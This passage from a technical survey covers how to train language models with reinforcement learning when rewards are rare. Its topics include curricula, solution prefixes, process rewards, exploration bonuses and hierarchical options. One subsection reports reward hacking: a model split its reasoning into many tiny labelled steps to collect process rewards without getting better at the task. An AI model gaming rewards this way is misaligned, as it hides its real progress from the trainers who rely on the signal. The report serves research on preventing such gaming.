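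NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that a base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. The 25-branch star-graph run stayed near zero for 250 steps before improving, so a short run can be misleading. But in Yue's experiment, coverage fell as training continued, so extra steps alone are not enough.

### New combinations of old skills

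The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine familiar steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a set of functions that transform text strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations absent from training, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

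In a separate post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on the individual functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that the negative pass@k results hold only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. This fits how pass@k is calculated, since a base model that solves nearly every problem in 256 attempts leaves little room for improvement.

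More reliable individual steps could explain part of such gains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that once each step becomes more reliable, the model can solve long chains that it was previously too unlikely to complete. This would look like a new ability when measured by pass@k, even though the model could already do each step. It can't fully explain Yuan's results, because if it did, practice on single functions should have been enough.

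In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each solution to the number puzzle Countdown as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions had tree shapes absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. The length of a solution therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a model can learn it.

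Other experiments found much weaker transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better transfer in programming, where models wrote simulations of moving objects. On unseen combinations, such as boxes that both rotate and move, the share of fully correct programs rose from near zero to 60–70 percent, but it stayed near zero for qualitatively new kinds of motion. The paper's explanation for the better transfer is that a program can often join two existing modules, while a mathematical proof may need a new idea to connect its parts.

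Differences in pretraining data explain some of the disagreement. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) pretrained models on two operations separately and found that GRPO could not teach them to apply one after the other. When 2.5 percent of the pretraining data contained the combination, the models reached 75 percent exact matches. Yuan's team started from a general language model, whose pretraining data probably included many kinds of nested operations, even if not these particular ones.

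In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) directly varied how far the new task was from pretraining. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. They counted a solution only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

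On problems within the pretraining range, GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. Training on the 11-to-14 problems also raised pass@128 on the 15-to-20 problems. The largest gain was 42 percent. Training on problems far beyond the base model's range didn't produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides mostly studied different levels of difficulty, since the pessimists tested familiar mathematics and code while the optimists tested tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

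The same study also varied how much of pretraining consisted of simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school when most problems were about a zoo. When these problems made up none or 0.1 percent of pretraining, reinforcement learning did not help the model transfer its skills to that setting. When they made up 1 percent, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. A small amount of coverage can therefore be enough for transfer, at least in models this small.

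Work from the second half of 2026 has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, support the optimists with experiments on an artificial grammar, where they know exactly what pretraining contained. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for the combinations. This agrees with both Yuan's results and *OMEGA*'s. The practical difficulty is that a combined task is useful for training only if the model sometimes completes it.

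*Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) covers a case where the pretrained model rarely produces a correct answer. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 percent accuracy after 80 million tokens. Models that first learned from worked examples of combined functions started at about 40 percent on chains drawn from all 21 functions, and at 48 percent on chains drawn from the 11 that keep a string's length unchanged. Reinforcement learning then raised these to about 50 and 61 percent with half the tokens. It helped once correct attempts were common, but most of the final accuracy came from the worked examples.

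## Can shorter tasks, partial solutions or step-by-step rewards bring the reward within reach?

When a model almost never completes a task, a trainer can shorten the task, start the model partway through a solution, reward individual steps, or explore with a method that uses less compute than the model. Any of these can raise the success rate enough for ordinary training to work from there. But each requires something that a pass-or-fail score doesn't provide, such as an easier version of the task, a known solution or a reliable checker.

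### Building long problems from short ones

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chains together school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to 10 dollars. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that, or 100 dollars. She has half the money, her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents, so she still needs 5 dollars. James then writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model sees the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if the last number is right. A program can build chains of any length without new human-written solutions.

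The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in stages, with 200 steps on single problems, 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Before training, the model solved 82.79 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54 percent of chains of two and 56.75 percent of chains of three, but it solved only 35.06 and 20.07 percent. More training on single problems raised accuracy on them to 86.8 percent, but raised accuracy on chains of two to only 37.1 percent.

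Motwani and colleagues therefore add a factor to the usual product of step accuracies:

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = 1.$$

Here $s_j$ is the chance that everything is right up to and including problem $j$, and $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem. The factor $\sigma_j$ stands for whatever else the chain requires at that point, such as keeping track of earlier results. The untrained model's scores imply that $\sigma_2$ is about 0.51 and $\sigma_3$ about 0.69. Because $\sigma_j$ is what the independence assumption leaves unexplained, we can tell from these values that something is missing but not which skill it is.

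| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| All five lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| In stages, from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

All the trained models used the same amount of compute. The staged curriculum works because each stage makes the next one easier to start. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6 percent of chains of four, compared with 6.7 percent before training. By the end, $\sigma_2$ had risen to about 0.79 and $\sigma_4$ from 0.40 to 0.60, while $\sigma_5$ had stayed near 0.6. The model therefore solved more chains of five because it got through the first four problems more often, not because it got better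 at the fifth.

Training only on chains of five made the model worse at them. The team attributes this to a lack of useful signal, but the untrained model solved 3.6 percent of these chains. At that rate, 44 percent of groups of sixteen attempts would contain at least one success. Training on a mix of lengths also lowered accuracy on chains of two well below the untrained model's, even though a fifth of the training problems were that length. A shortage of rewards probably doesn't fully explain either failure.

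The staged training also improved results on some other tasks. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, compared with 6.9 percent after training on single GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 22.9 to 47.1 percent on propositional logic puzzles but fell from 3.7 to 2.6 percent on geometry puzzles. The trained model also solved more chains of six to eight problems within 128 attempts than the untrained model did, although it had never trained on chains that long.

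### Why a curriculum can avoid the exponential cost

Motwani and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that a curriculum can reduce the number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. Their proof uses the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which is the squared size of the average update divided by its variance. With a reward only at the end, this ratio is proportional to $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts in a batch and $s_h$ is the success probability on a chain of $h$ steps. If training uses only chains of the full length $H$, the batch must grow exponentially with $H$ because $s_H$ shrinks exponentially.

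A curriculum adds a step only when the model gets the current last step right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. To complete all $H$ steps with probability at least $c$, the model needs an $\varepsilon$ of about $-\ln c / H$. It then reaches each new step at least a fraction $c$ of the time, and the batch only has to grow in proportion to $H$.

For example, suppose a task has ten steps, the model starts with a 25 percent chance of getting each one right, and the target is a 50 percent success rate on the whole task. Training on the full task from the beginning starts with a success rate of about one in a million. With a curriculum that adds one step at a time, the model has to reach 93.3 percent on each step before the next is added. When the tenth step is added, the model gets through the first nine about 54 percent of the time, so it earns the reward in about 13 percent of attempts.

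The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters, apart from a shared set for basic accuracy, and that the model doesn't forget earlier steps. The experiment doesn't test the result directly. It moved to the next length after 200 training steps, whether or not the model had mastered the current one, and even its hardest training task had a starting success rate of 3.6 percent, far above one in a million.

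Long training examples are often scarce, so the team also tried curricula with more short chains and fewer long ones. A mild shift towards short chains gave about the same accuracy but required more training.

### When easier problems get in the way

Adding easier problems can also reduce a model's gains on hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on 256 of these alone raised single-attempt accuracy on them from 0.57 to 13.6 percent. Accuracy on the hard problems reached only 8.2 percent when training also included 256 problems that the model already solved about 30 percent of the time, and 2.2 percent when it included about 1,000 easy problems.

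Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, and this hinders learning on problems where it doesn't. They isolated the effect by training on just one easy problem and one hard one. Progress on the hard problem slowed greatly when the easy problem was on an unrelated subject, but much less when the two were closely related.

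This may explain why easier star graphs helped a model learn hard ones, since both require checking branches and following them. But related tasks aren't enough on their own, because Motwani and colleagues' mixed run failed even though short chains are parts of longer ones. Their training succeeded when they introduced the lengths in order, whereas the star-graph mixture worked without any order.

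The experiment with hard problems alone also shows that a problem can still be within reach after 128 failed attempts. At a success rate of 0.57 percent, fewer than one in twenty groups of eight attempts contains a success, yet ordinary token sampling still led to a large improvement. Adding an entropy bonus or relaxing the limit on updates did not increase the number of problems the model could solve. Both changes made the model's entropy rise sharply, and with the bonus it never recovered.

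### Starting partway through a solution

A trainer with a correct solution can show the model most of it and ask the model to finish, then reveal a little less once the model can do that reliably. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* why moving the start backwards helps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and only has to do the last one, it succeeds with probability $p$. After it has learned that step, it can start one step earlier and again succeed with probability about $p$, because only the earlier step is still uncertain.

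The same reasoning applies to rare required decisions with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$. Moving the start backwards reduces the average number of attempts needed from $1/(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_m)$ to about

$$\frac{1}{q_1} + \frac{1}{q_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{q_m}.$$

Three decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of being correct, now take 300 attempts rather than a million. The real number is higher, because the model needs several successes to learn each decision and may not make the later ones perfectly. But each additional decision adds to the number of attempts instead of multiplying it.

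AdaBack, a method from Amani and colleagues, adjusts the starting point separately for each training problem. If the model's average reward on a problem falls below a threshold, the trainer reveals more of the solution next time, and otherwise it reveals less. Amani and colleagues tested it on an artificial task in which the model reads 16 bits and writes a pair of bits for each. One bit in the pair can be anything, but the other must record whether the number of ones so far, in both the input and the free bits, is odd or even. A model that guesses in the right format succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts, but half the time if it is shown everything except the last pair.

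With 1,024 worked examples, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that first imitated the examples and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond the small reward for correct formatting. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3, an older method that draws starting points evenly from the whole solution and doesn't adapt them, was still at a reward of 0.8 after 16,000 iterations. But AdaBack gave no benefit for models already trained to follow instructions, or for problem types that pretraining had covered well. In those cases, the model was presumably already getting the rewards it needed, or its outputs varied too little for it to explore.

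### Where the partial solutions come from

A model's own rare successes can serve as the known solutions. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model had solved each one once, then made three prefixes from each solution by cutting it at random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length. Their method, PrefixRL, trains the model on the original problems, both with and without these prefixes. When there is a prefix, it updates the model only on the tokens that follow, so the model never learns to copy the prefix.

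For five of the problems, the team measured accuracy at different prefix lengths. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped sharply. This pattern would be expected if the solution required a decision that the model rarely makes, and it is more direct evidence for such decisions than the token-replacement experiments on AIME problems.

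However, if the prefix contains the decision that the model never makes, finishing the solution gives the model no practice at making it. Yet training only on problems with prefixes also improved the model's accuracy without them. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix at all. This took many more training steps when all the training prefixes were very long. Setlur and colleagues call the effect back-generalization and attribute it to internal representations that the model shares between the versions of a problem with and without a prefix.

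On one problem, about 90 percent of the model's attempts initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, because many of the prefixes did. That share fell steadily during training, while a different theorem, which had appeared in under 2 percent of attempts, became more common. The same change appeared when the model worked without a prefix. Keywords are a rough guide to strategy, but the result suggests that a partial solution can help a model find a method that the solution doesn't use.

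At equal compute, PrefixRL was about twice as efficient as the best alternative, imitating the correct solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than three times as high. On the 2025 AIME, single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent. These comparisons include the compute used to find the solutions, which depends on how rare they are. Finding 1,000 solutions takes about a million attempts if one in a thousand succeeds, and about a billion if one in a million does. PrefixRL uses rare successes much more efficiently, but the base model still has to find them. Solutions from a different model gave similar results, which avoids this problem if a more capable model is available.

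Giving the model the opening of a human solution can also bring the reward within reach. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues found the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings.

| Training problems | 1 attempt, no openings | 1 attempt, with openings | 16 attempts, no openings | 16 attempts, with openings |
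|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

The figures are for the hard training problems, with no help at test time. The openings helped most when there were many easy problems, probably because the openings gave the hard ones steady rewards too. Imitating the full human solutions did far worse, with 2.0 percent accuracy in one attempt, because people write mathematics very differently from how the model reasons.

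The opening for each problem never got shorter, so the model had to get from the bare problem to the end of the opening by itself. Qu and colleagues suggest that it did this by restating the early steps in its own words, which gave it practice in situations it could also reach alone. To test this, they instructed the model to continue without repeating or referring to the opening. This instruction raised the number of problems it solved with the opening and lowered the number it solved without the opening, as their explanation predicts.

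Trainers can also put hints in the prompt. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which many hard problems went for long stretches without a correct attempt. Its method adds hints during training, which changes what the model samples but leaves the reward the same. As with prefixes, an attempt with a hint earns the reward only if it reaches the right answer.

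### Rewarding correct steps

A process reward gives credit for partial progress. In theory, with a perfect check after every token, the sampling needed to find a solution grows linearly with its length instead of exponentially. But the checker is usually another model, and it makes mistakes.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems. In 88 percent of them, at least one step was correct before the first error, and on average these correct early steps made up 34 percent of the total. Ordinary GRPO penalizes these correct steps whenever another attempt in the group succeeds, and ignores them when every attempt fails.

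Their method, VPPO, uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model to score each step, and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. Every token in a successful attempt gets a value of 1. In a failed attempt, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's average value from each token's value. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, and the correct opening makes up 34 percent of each response. The average is 0.17, so the tokens in the opening end up with +0.33 and the later ones with −0.17. The group provides a training signal even though every attempt failed, and that signal encourages the model to keep the opening and try a different continuation.

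VPPO improved on GRPO by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points over eight benchmarks for three Qwen models. The chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts rose by 2.5 to 6.6 points. Two other methods combined the same kind of step information into a single score for the whole response. One did worse than GRPO on all three models, and the other did worse on two.

Liu and colleagues also report a test on the 2025 AIME in which a correct opening seemed to help the model. On eight of the 30 questions, the model failed all 32 attempts but found a solution when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. Part of the improvement may come from trying more often, because they sampled 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 further attempts at a question. A model with a 0.1 percent success rate would have a 64 percent chance of solving a question at least once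 in 1,024 ordinary attempts.

VPPO can only reinforce correct steps that the model already takes. If the model rarely takes the next required step, discouraging one wrong continuation mostly makes other wrong continuations more likely. The method helps when the model is reasonably likely to find the right continuation once it stops producing its usual one.

On the AIME problem where an outcome reward had raised accuracy only to 10.2 percent, Clay and colleagues raised it to 92.2 percent with a well-designed process reward. They had a language model check for five milestones in the correct solution, with a larger reward for each one. The trained model often reached the answer by a different route from the solution they had used to set up the experiment. But they designed the milestones for that one problem, using a known solution, and doing the same for thousands of problems would take far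 more work. A version of the model they had trained to avoid the right answer never recovered it, though it learned to reach many of the milestones.

### Why some step-by-step scores contain no information

VinePPO's step scores didn't help in the star-graph experiments because they came only from the model's own continuations, which all failed. The checkers in Liu's and Clay's experiments evaluate the step itself, so they can recognise a correct one even if no attempt has ever succeeded. Intermediate rewards can therefore get training started when they use outside knowledge, but not when the trainer estimates them from attempts that always fail. The outside knowledge also has to suit the model, since step scores from much stronger models didn't help on the star graphs either.

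Some outside checkers learn from sampled continuations, though usually on problems where some of the continuations succeed. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that step labels made this way are often worse than human ones, and describe a remedy that combines the two kinds of label. A checker that learned on easier problems can still judge steps on a problem the model never solves, but its judgement may not be reliable there.

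### How models game step rewards

A model can learn to collect process rewards without getting better at the task. Liu's team identified steps by looking for the words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. When they rewarded everything before the first error, the model began to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. An error then invalidated only a short step, so the text before it still earned a reward.

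Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the question. The number of steps then grew much less, and accuracy improved. They acknowledge that the method still depends on the model labelling its own steps, and that the length they chose is unlikely to be best everywhere.

Partial credit can also reward near misses too much. In the film-quotation task, Clay and colleagues replaced the reward for the exact line with one for similarity to it. A model that had produced the line only 10 percent of the time with the exact reward produced it nearly half the time with the similarity reward. But a version that already produced the line fairly often was less accurate with the similarity reward than with the exact one, probably because an almost correct line received nearly as much reward. A trainer could use partial credit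 to get the first successes and then switch to the outcome reward.

### Novelty bonuses and promising states

A trainer without a solution or a checker can reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations, which provides a signal before the first success. The simplest method counts visits to each state and gives a larger bonus for rarely visited ones. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, note that counting works well where there are few distinct states, and on Atari games, but often works poorly when observations are complex or continuous. A common alternative is to train a network to predict what the agent will observe, and to reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. An agent rewarded this way can get stuck watching a television that shows random noise, because the noise is always unpredictable even though there is nothing to learn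 from it.

Mohamed and colleagues propose a bonus that avoids the trap. They train a network to tell which later states belong to the same attempt as a given state and action, and pay the agent when the match is weak. If the network learned this perfectly, the average bonus for action $a$ in state $s$ would be

$$H[S_f \mid s,a] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_f)\big],$$

where $s_f$ is a later state and $p(s_f)$ is how often such states occur in the agent's past experience. The entropy $H$ is high when the action leaves many futures open, while the other term favours futures made up of states that the agent has already visited. Random noise looks the same whatever the agent did before, so it doesn't help the network match states and leaves the bonus unchanged. The authors report that the method visited more of the environment than earlier ones in mazes, in robot manipulation and in a survival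 game.

None of these measures carries over easily to text. Nearly every long response is new to the model, so counting gives nearly all of them the same bonus. A bonus for unpredictability would reward meaningless text, which is very hard to predict. A useful measure would have to reward new ideas and ignore new wording.

An agent can also remember promising states and return to them to explore further, as in Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019. On the combination lock, an agent that resumed from the furthest position reached would not lose its progress after a wrong turn, so the attempts needed would no longer grow exponentially with the number of positions.

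Go-Explore requires an environment that the learner can reset, or some other reliable way to return to an earlier state. A game simulator can restore a saved position, but a robot can't undo a fall and an office assistant can't unsend an email. Qu and colleagues liken their own method to Go-Explore, with the opening of a human solution used in place of a saved state.

A language model can easily restart from an unfinished text, but it is hard to decide which unfinished texts are promising. A checker that finds the first error could be used to choose them. Liu and colleagues suggest storing correct openings and having the model practise finishing them, but leave this to future work.

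### Letting a small network explore first

Exploration takes less computation if a smaller network does it. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used "scouts", networks with roughly 10,000 parameters, to learn games such as a small Sudoku and a two-by-two Rubik's Cube. The scouts choose moves directly, without generating text, and can play very quickly on an ordinary processor. A program then turns their games into written dialogues, which the language model first imitates and then improves on through reinforcement learning.

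| Training of a 3-billion-parameter model | Sudoku | Cube, three turns from solved | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Imitating the scouts | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On the cube, the scout explored for about ten minutes without GPUs. The full procedure took 9.6 GPU hours, compared with 24 for reinforcement learning alone. Much of the saving came from shorter responses, because the scouts' games contain no written reasoning and the model that imitated them wrote less.

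A weak scout can be enough. Wang and colleagues also used scouts that had completed only a tenth of their training and won 55 percent of Sudoku games and 34 percent of cube games. The language model ended up winning 98 percent of Sudoku games and 60 percent of cube games. Imitation therefore only has to get the model to succeed sometimes.

The scouts use standard reinforcement learning, so rewards are still just as rare, but each attempt takes much less compute. That is enough when the game is small and fast and has few possible moves. The scouts also need a program that can translate their moves into text. For a task like proving a theorem, where most of the useful knowledge comes from pretraining, a network with 10,000 parameters would have almost no chance of finding a first success for the language model to imitate.

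## How does choosing among multi-step actions shrink the search?

If every choice sets off ten moves, a learner needs only six correct choices to complete a sixty-move task. Researchers call this temporal abstraction, because the learner treats a run of elementary actions as one choice. The learner needs a set of useful multi-step actions, but it doesn't need a worked solution or a step-by-step checker.

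### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced the usual definition of a multi-step action, called an option, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option consists of an initiation set that lists the states where it may start, a policy that picks the elementary actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open.

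The option's policy responds to each new state, so a robot whose hand slips off the knob can reach again. A macroaction is a simpler option that plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. An elementary action also counts as a one-step option, so a learner can choose from both short and long actions. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level policy makes these choices and lower-level policies carry them out.

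One option may last three steps and the next twenty, so decisions come at irregular intervals. Sutton and colleagues show that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options becomes a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can take different amounts of time. Standard learning methods still work there after a small change to the formula for an action's value. If a learner starts option $o$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards, the value is

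$$Q^*(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q^*(s',o')\,\Big].$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the option lasts, $s'$ is the state where it stops, and $r$ is the reward collected on the way. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a ten-step option multiplies the value of $s'$ by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, just as ten separate moves would. Grouping moves into options therefore changes the number of decisions the learner makes but not the value of a given route.

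### Sixty moves or six choices

Suppose a robot has to make sixty moves, choosing from four each time, and only one sequence earns the reward. There are $4^{60}$ sequences, or about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$. Now suppose the robot instead chooses among four options of ten moves each, and one sequence of six options completes the task. There are only $4^6 = 4{,}096$ such sequences. If each option works 90 percent of the time, a robot that chooses uniformly at random gets the reward about once in 7,700 attempts.

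In general, if an agent makes $n$ decisions, each among $m$ options that each work with probability $\rho$, its chance of success is $(\rho/m)^n$. This chance still falls exponentially with the number of decisions, but there are far fewer decisions.

| Available choices | Decisions needed | Sequences | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves | 60 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ |
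| Four options | 6 | 4,096 | 7,700 |
| Sixteen options | 6 | 16.8 million | 31.6 million |
| Four options and four moves | 6 | 262,144 | 493,000 |
| The same, with one needed option missing | 15 | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{13}$ |

The search shrinks because the four options leave out nearly all possible ten-move sequences. If the robot could choose any ten-move sequence as an option, it would have 1,048,576 options, and six choices among them would again give $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ possibilities, so the length of the options doesn't shrink the search by itself. An option that works 90 percent of the time gets each of its ten moves right about 99 percent of the time, so the four options already contain most of the solution.

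The saving shrinks quickly when there are more options to choose from or when the options are less reliable. With sixteen options instead of four, success becomes 4,096 times rarer. If there are four options but each works only half the time, the average number of attempts needed rises from 7,700 to about 262,000.

A missing option is a bigger problem, because a robot that can choose only options can never earn the reward if one of the six it needs isn't among them. Sutton and colleagues show this in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where each room has two options that lead to its doorways. When the goal is in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone can't fully solve the task, because none of them stops there.

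Keeping single moves alongside the options makes every goal reachable, but it gives the robot eight choices at each decision instead of four. When no option is missing, the extra choices make success 64 times rarer. When one is missing, the robot has to choose five options and ten single moves correctly, which takes about 60 trillion attempts. If it could choose only among single moves where the option is missing and only among options elsewhere, it would have four choices at each decision and need about 1.8 billion attempts.

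Options therefore shrink the search if there are few of them, they are reliable, and some sequence of them solves the task. Yunis, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Subwords as Skills*, faced the same requirements when they built a set of sixteen skills, each up to ten actions long, from recorded demonstrations. They kept the set small because similar skills compete for probability, which makes exploration harder. They acknowledge that a new task could require a sequence of actions that none of their skills contains.

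The arithmetic overstates the difficulty of their tasks, though, because it is based on only one sequence working. Sixteen skills and a route of thirty choices give about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ sequences, as many as in the sixty-move task. Yet all five of their training runs succeeded in a medium-sized maze with a reward only at the goal, presumably because many sequences reach it.

### When the starting policy is already good

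So far we have compared against a robot that picks its moves uniformly, but a pretrained policy may do much better. If it gets each of the sixty moves right 95 percent of the time, it completes the task about once in 22 attempts. Switching to a uniform choice among the four options would then make success about 350 times rarer. The two approaches succeed equally often when the policy gets about 86 percent of moves right.

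A pretrained policy might also choose well among options. If it picked the right one 70 percent of the time, it would succeed about once in 16 attempts, which is hardly better than once in 22. Options therefore help little when a model already succeeds fairly often. They help much more when the model almost never succeeds because it rarely makes a few required decisions, provided that the option set makes those decisions likely.

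### Tasks that share no patterns

Some tasks have no small set of useful options. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tasks in which actions have predictable results and only reaching the goal earns a reward. They measured how incompressible the solutions are, meaning how little those from different starting states have in common. An option for a sequence of actions that appears in many solutions shortens all of them, but if the solutions share nothing, an option that helps find one hinders the search for the others.

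If a lock has two buttons and a two-press code, and all four codes are equally likely, random pressing takes four attempts on average to open it. Adding a third button that presses the first one twice lowers the average for the code 1-1 to 2.25 attempts, but raises it to nine for each of the other three codes. The overall average rises to 7.3. The extra button helps only if 1-1 is much more common than the other codes. For example, if 1-1 is the code four times in five, the overall average with the extra button is 3.6.

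Li and colleagues prove that in some environments, adding macroactions always makes exploration harder, regardless of their number or what they do. The proof covers cases where nearly every sequence of actions solves some starting state, and where each state's importance roughly matches the probability that random play solves it. More flexible options, which can act differently in different states, can still help in these environments.

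They also compared learning with and without options in four environments, using options from an automatic method called LOVE.

| Environment | Incompressibility | Steps needed with options, as a share of steps without |
|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Visiting objects in a grid | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Two-by-two Rubik's Cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

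Options cut the experience needed by a factor of thousands or more in the two environments with the most compressible solutions. On the two puzzles they saved about a third, with standard errors of nearly 0.2, so the difference between the puzzles means little. The researchers recorded the share of experience still needed as 1 whenever options failed to help, so these figures can't show whether options ever slowed learning. But the larger savings with more compressible solutions agree with the theory, and the researchers found a similar pattern in the same four environments when they tested macroactions with four learning algorithms.

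### Fewer decisions to credit

Options should also make credit assignment easier, because after a success the learner has to judge six decisions instead of sixty. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare this to a researcher who reviews an experiment by checking the choice of data or metric before looking for a mistaken keystroke.

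In the four-room grid, the planner starts with only the goal's value and works backwards, updating every cell on each pass. With single moves, correct values spread by one cell per pass. With the doorway options and a goal in a doorway, they spread by one room per pass, and the planner had a complete, optimal plan after two passes. With the goal in the middle of a room and both single moves and doorway options available, it had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth pass. By then, single moves alone would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal.

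But each added option is one more action to evaluate in every state. Li and colleagues estimate the difficulty of learning from existing experience as the number of actions times the length of the shortest solution. For the sixty-move task, this is $4 \times 60 = 240$ without options and $8 \times 6 = 48$ with four options added. With forty options added, it rises to $44 \times 6 = 264$, which is worse than having none. The search is still vastly easier with forty options, because there are about 7 billion sequences of six choices, compared with about $10^{36}$ sequences of sixty moves without options. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that options help exploration more than they help learning from experience.

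### What the formal guarantees assume

*PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2014) gave the first formal analysis of how much experience a learner needs when it uses options, or multi-step actions. Bounds on the experience needed grow with the number of actions and the number of decisions in an attempt, and a small set of long options can reduce both.

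Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analysed regret, which is the reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. Their learner explores optimistically and chooses from a fixed set of options. Leaving out logarithms and a second term, their upper limit on its regret after $n$ decisions is proportional to

$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,n},$$

where $A$ is the number of options and $S$ the number of states in which an option can start or stop. $D$ is the time needed, on average, to travel between the two states that are furthest apart.

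If options last ten steps and nothing else changes, the learner makes a tenth as many decisions in the same time, and this limit falls by a factor of about 3.2. This reduction is far smaller than the one in the sixty-move example, because a learner with directed exploration doesn't need the exponentially many attempts that random sampling does.

The reduction is larger if options start and stop in only a few states, such as the doorways of a building. It is smaller if options force detours, because $D$ counts elementary steps, not decisions. If the best policy made of options collects less reward than the best policy made of single moves, the learner keeps losing that difference while it is limited to options.

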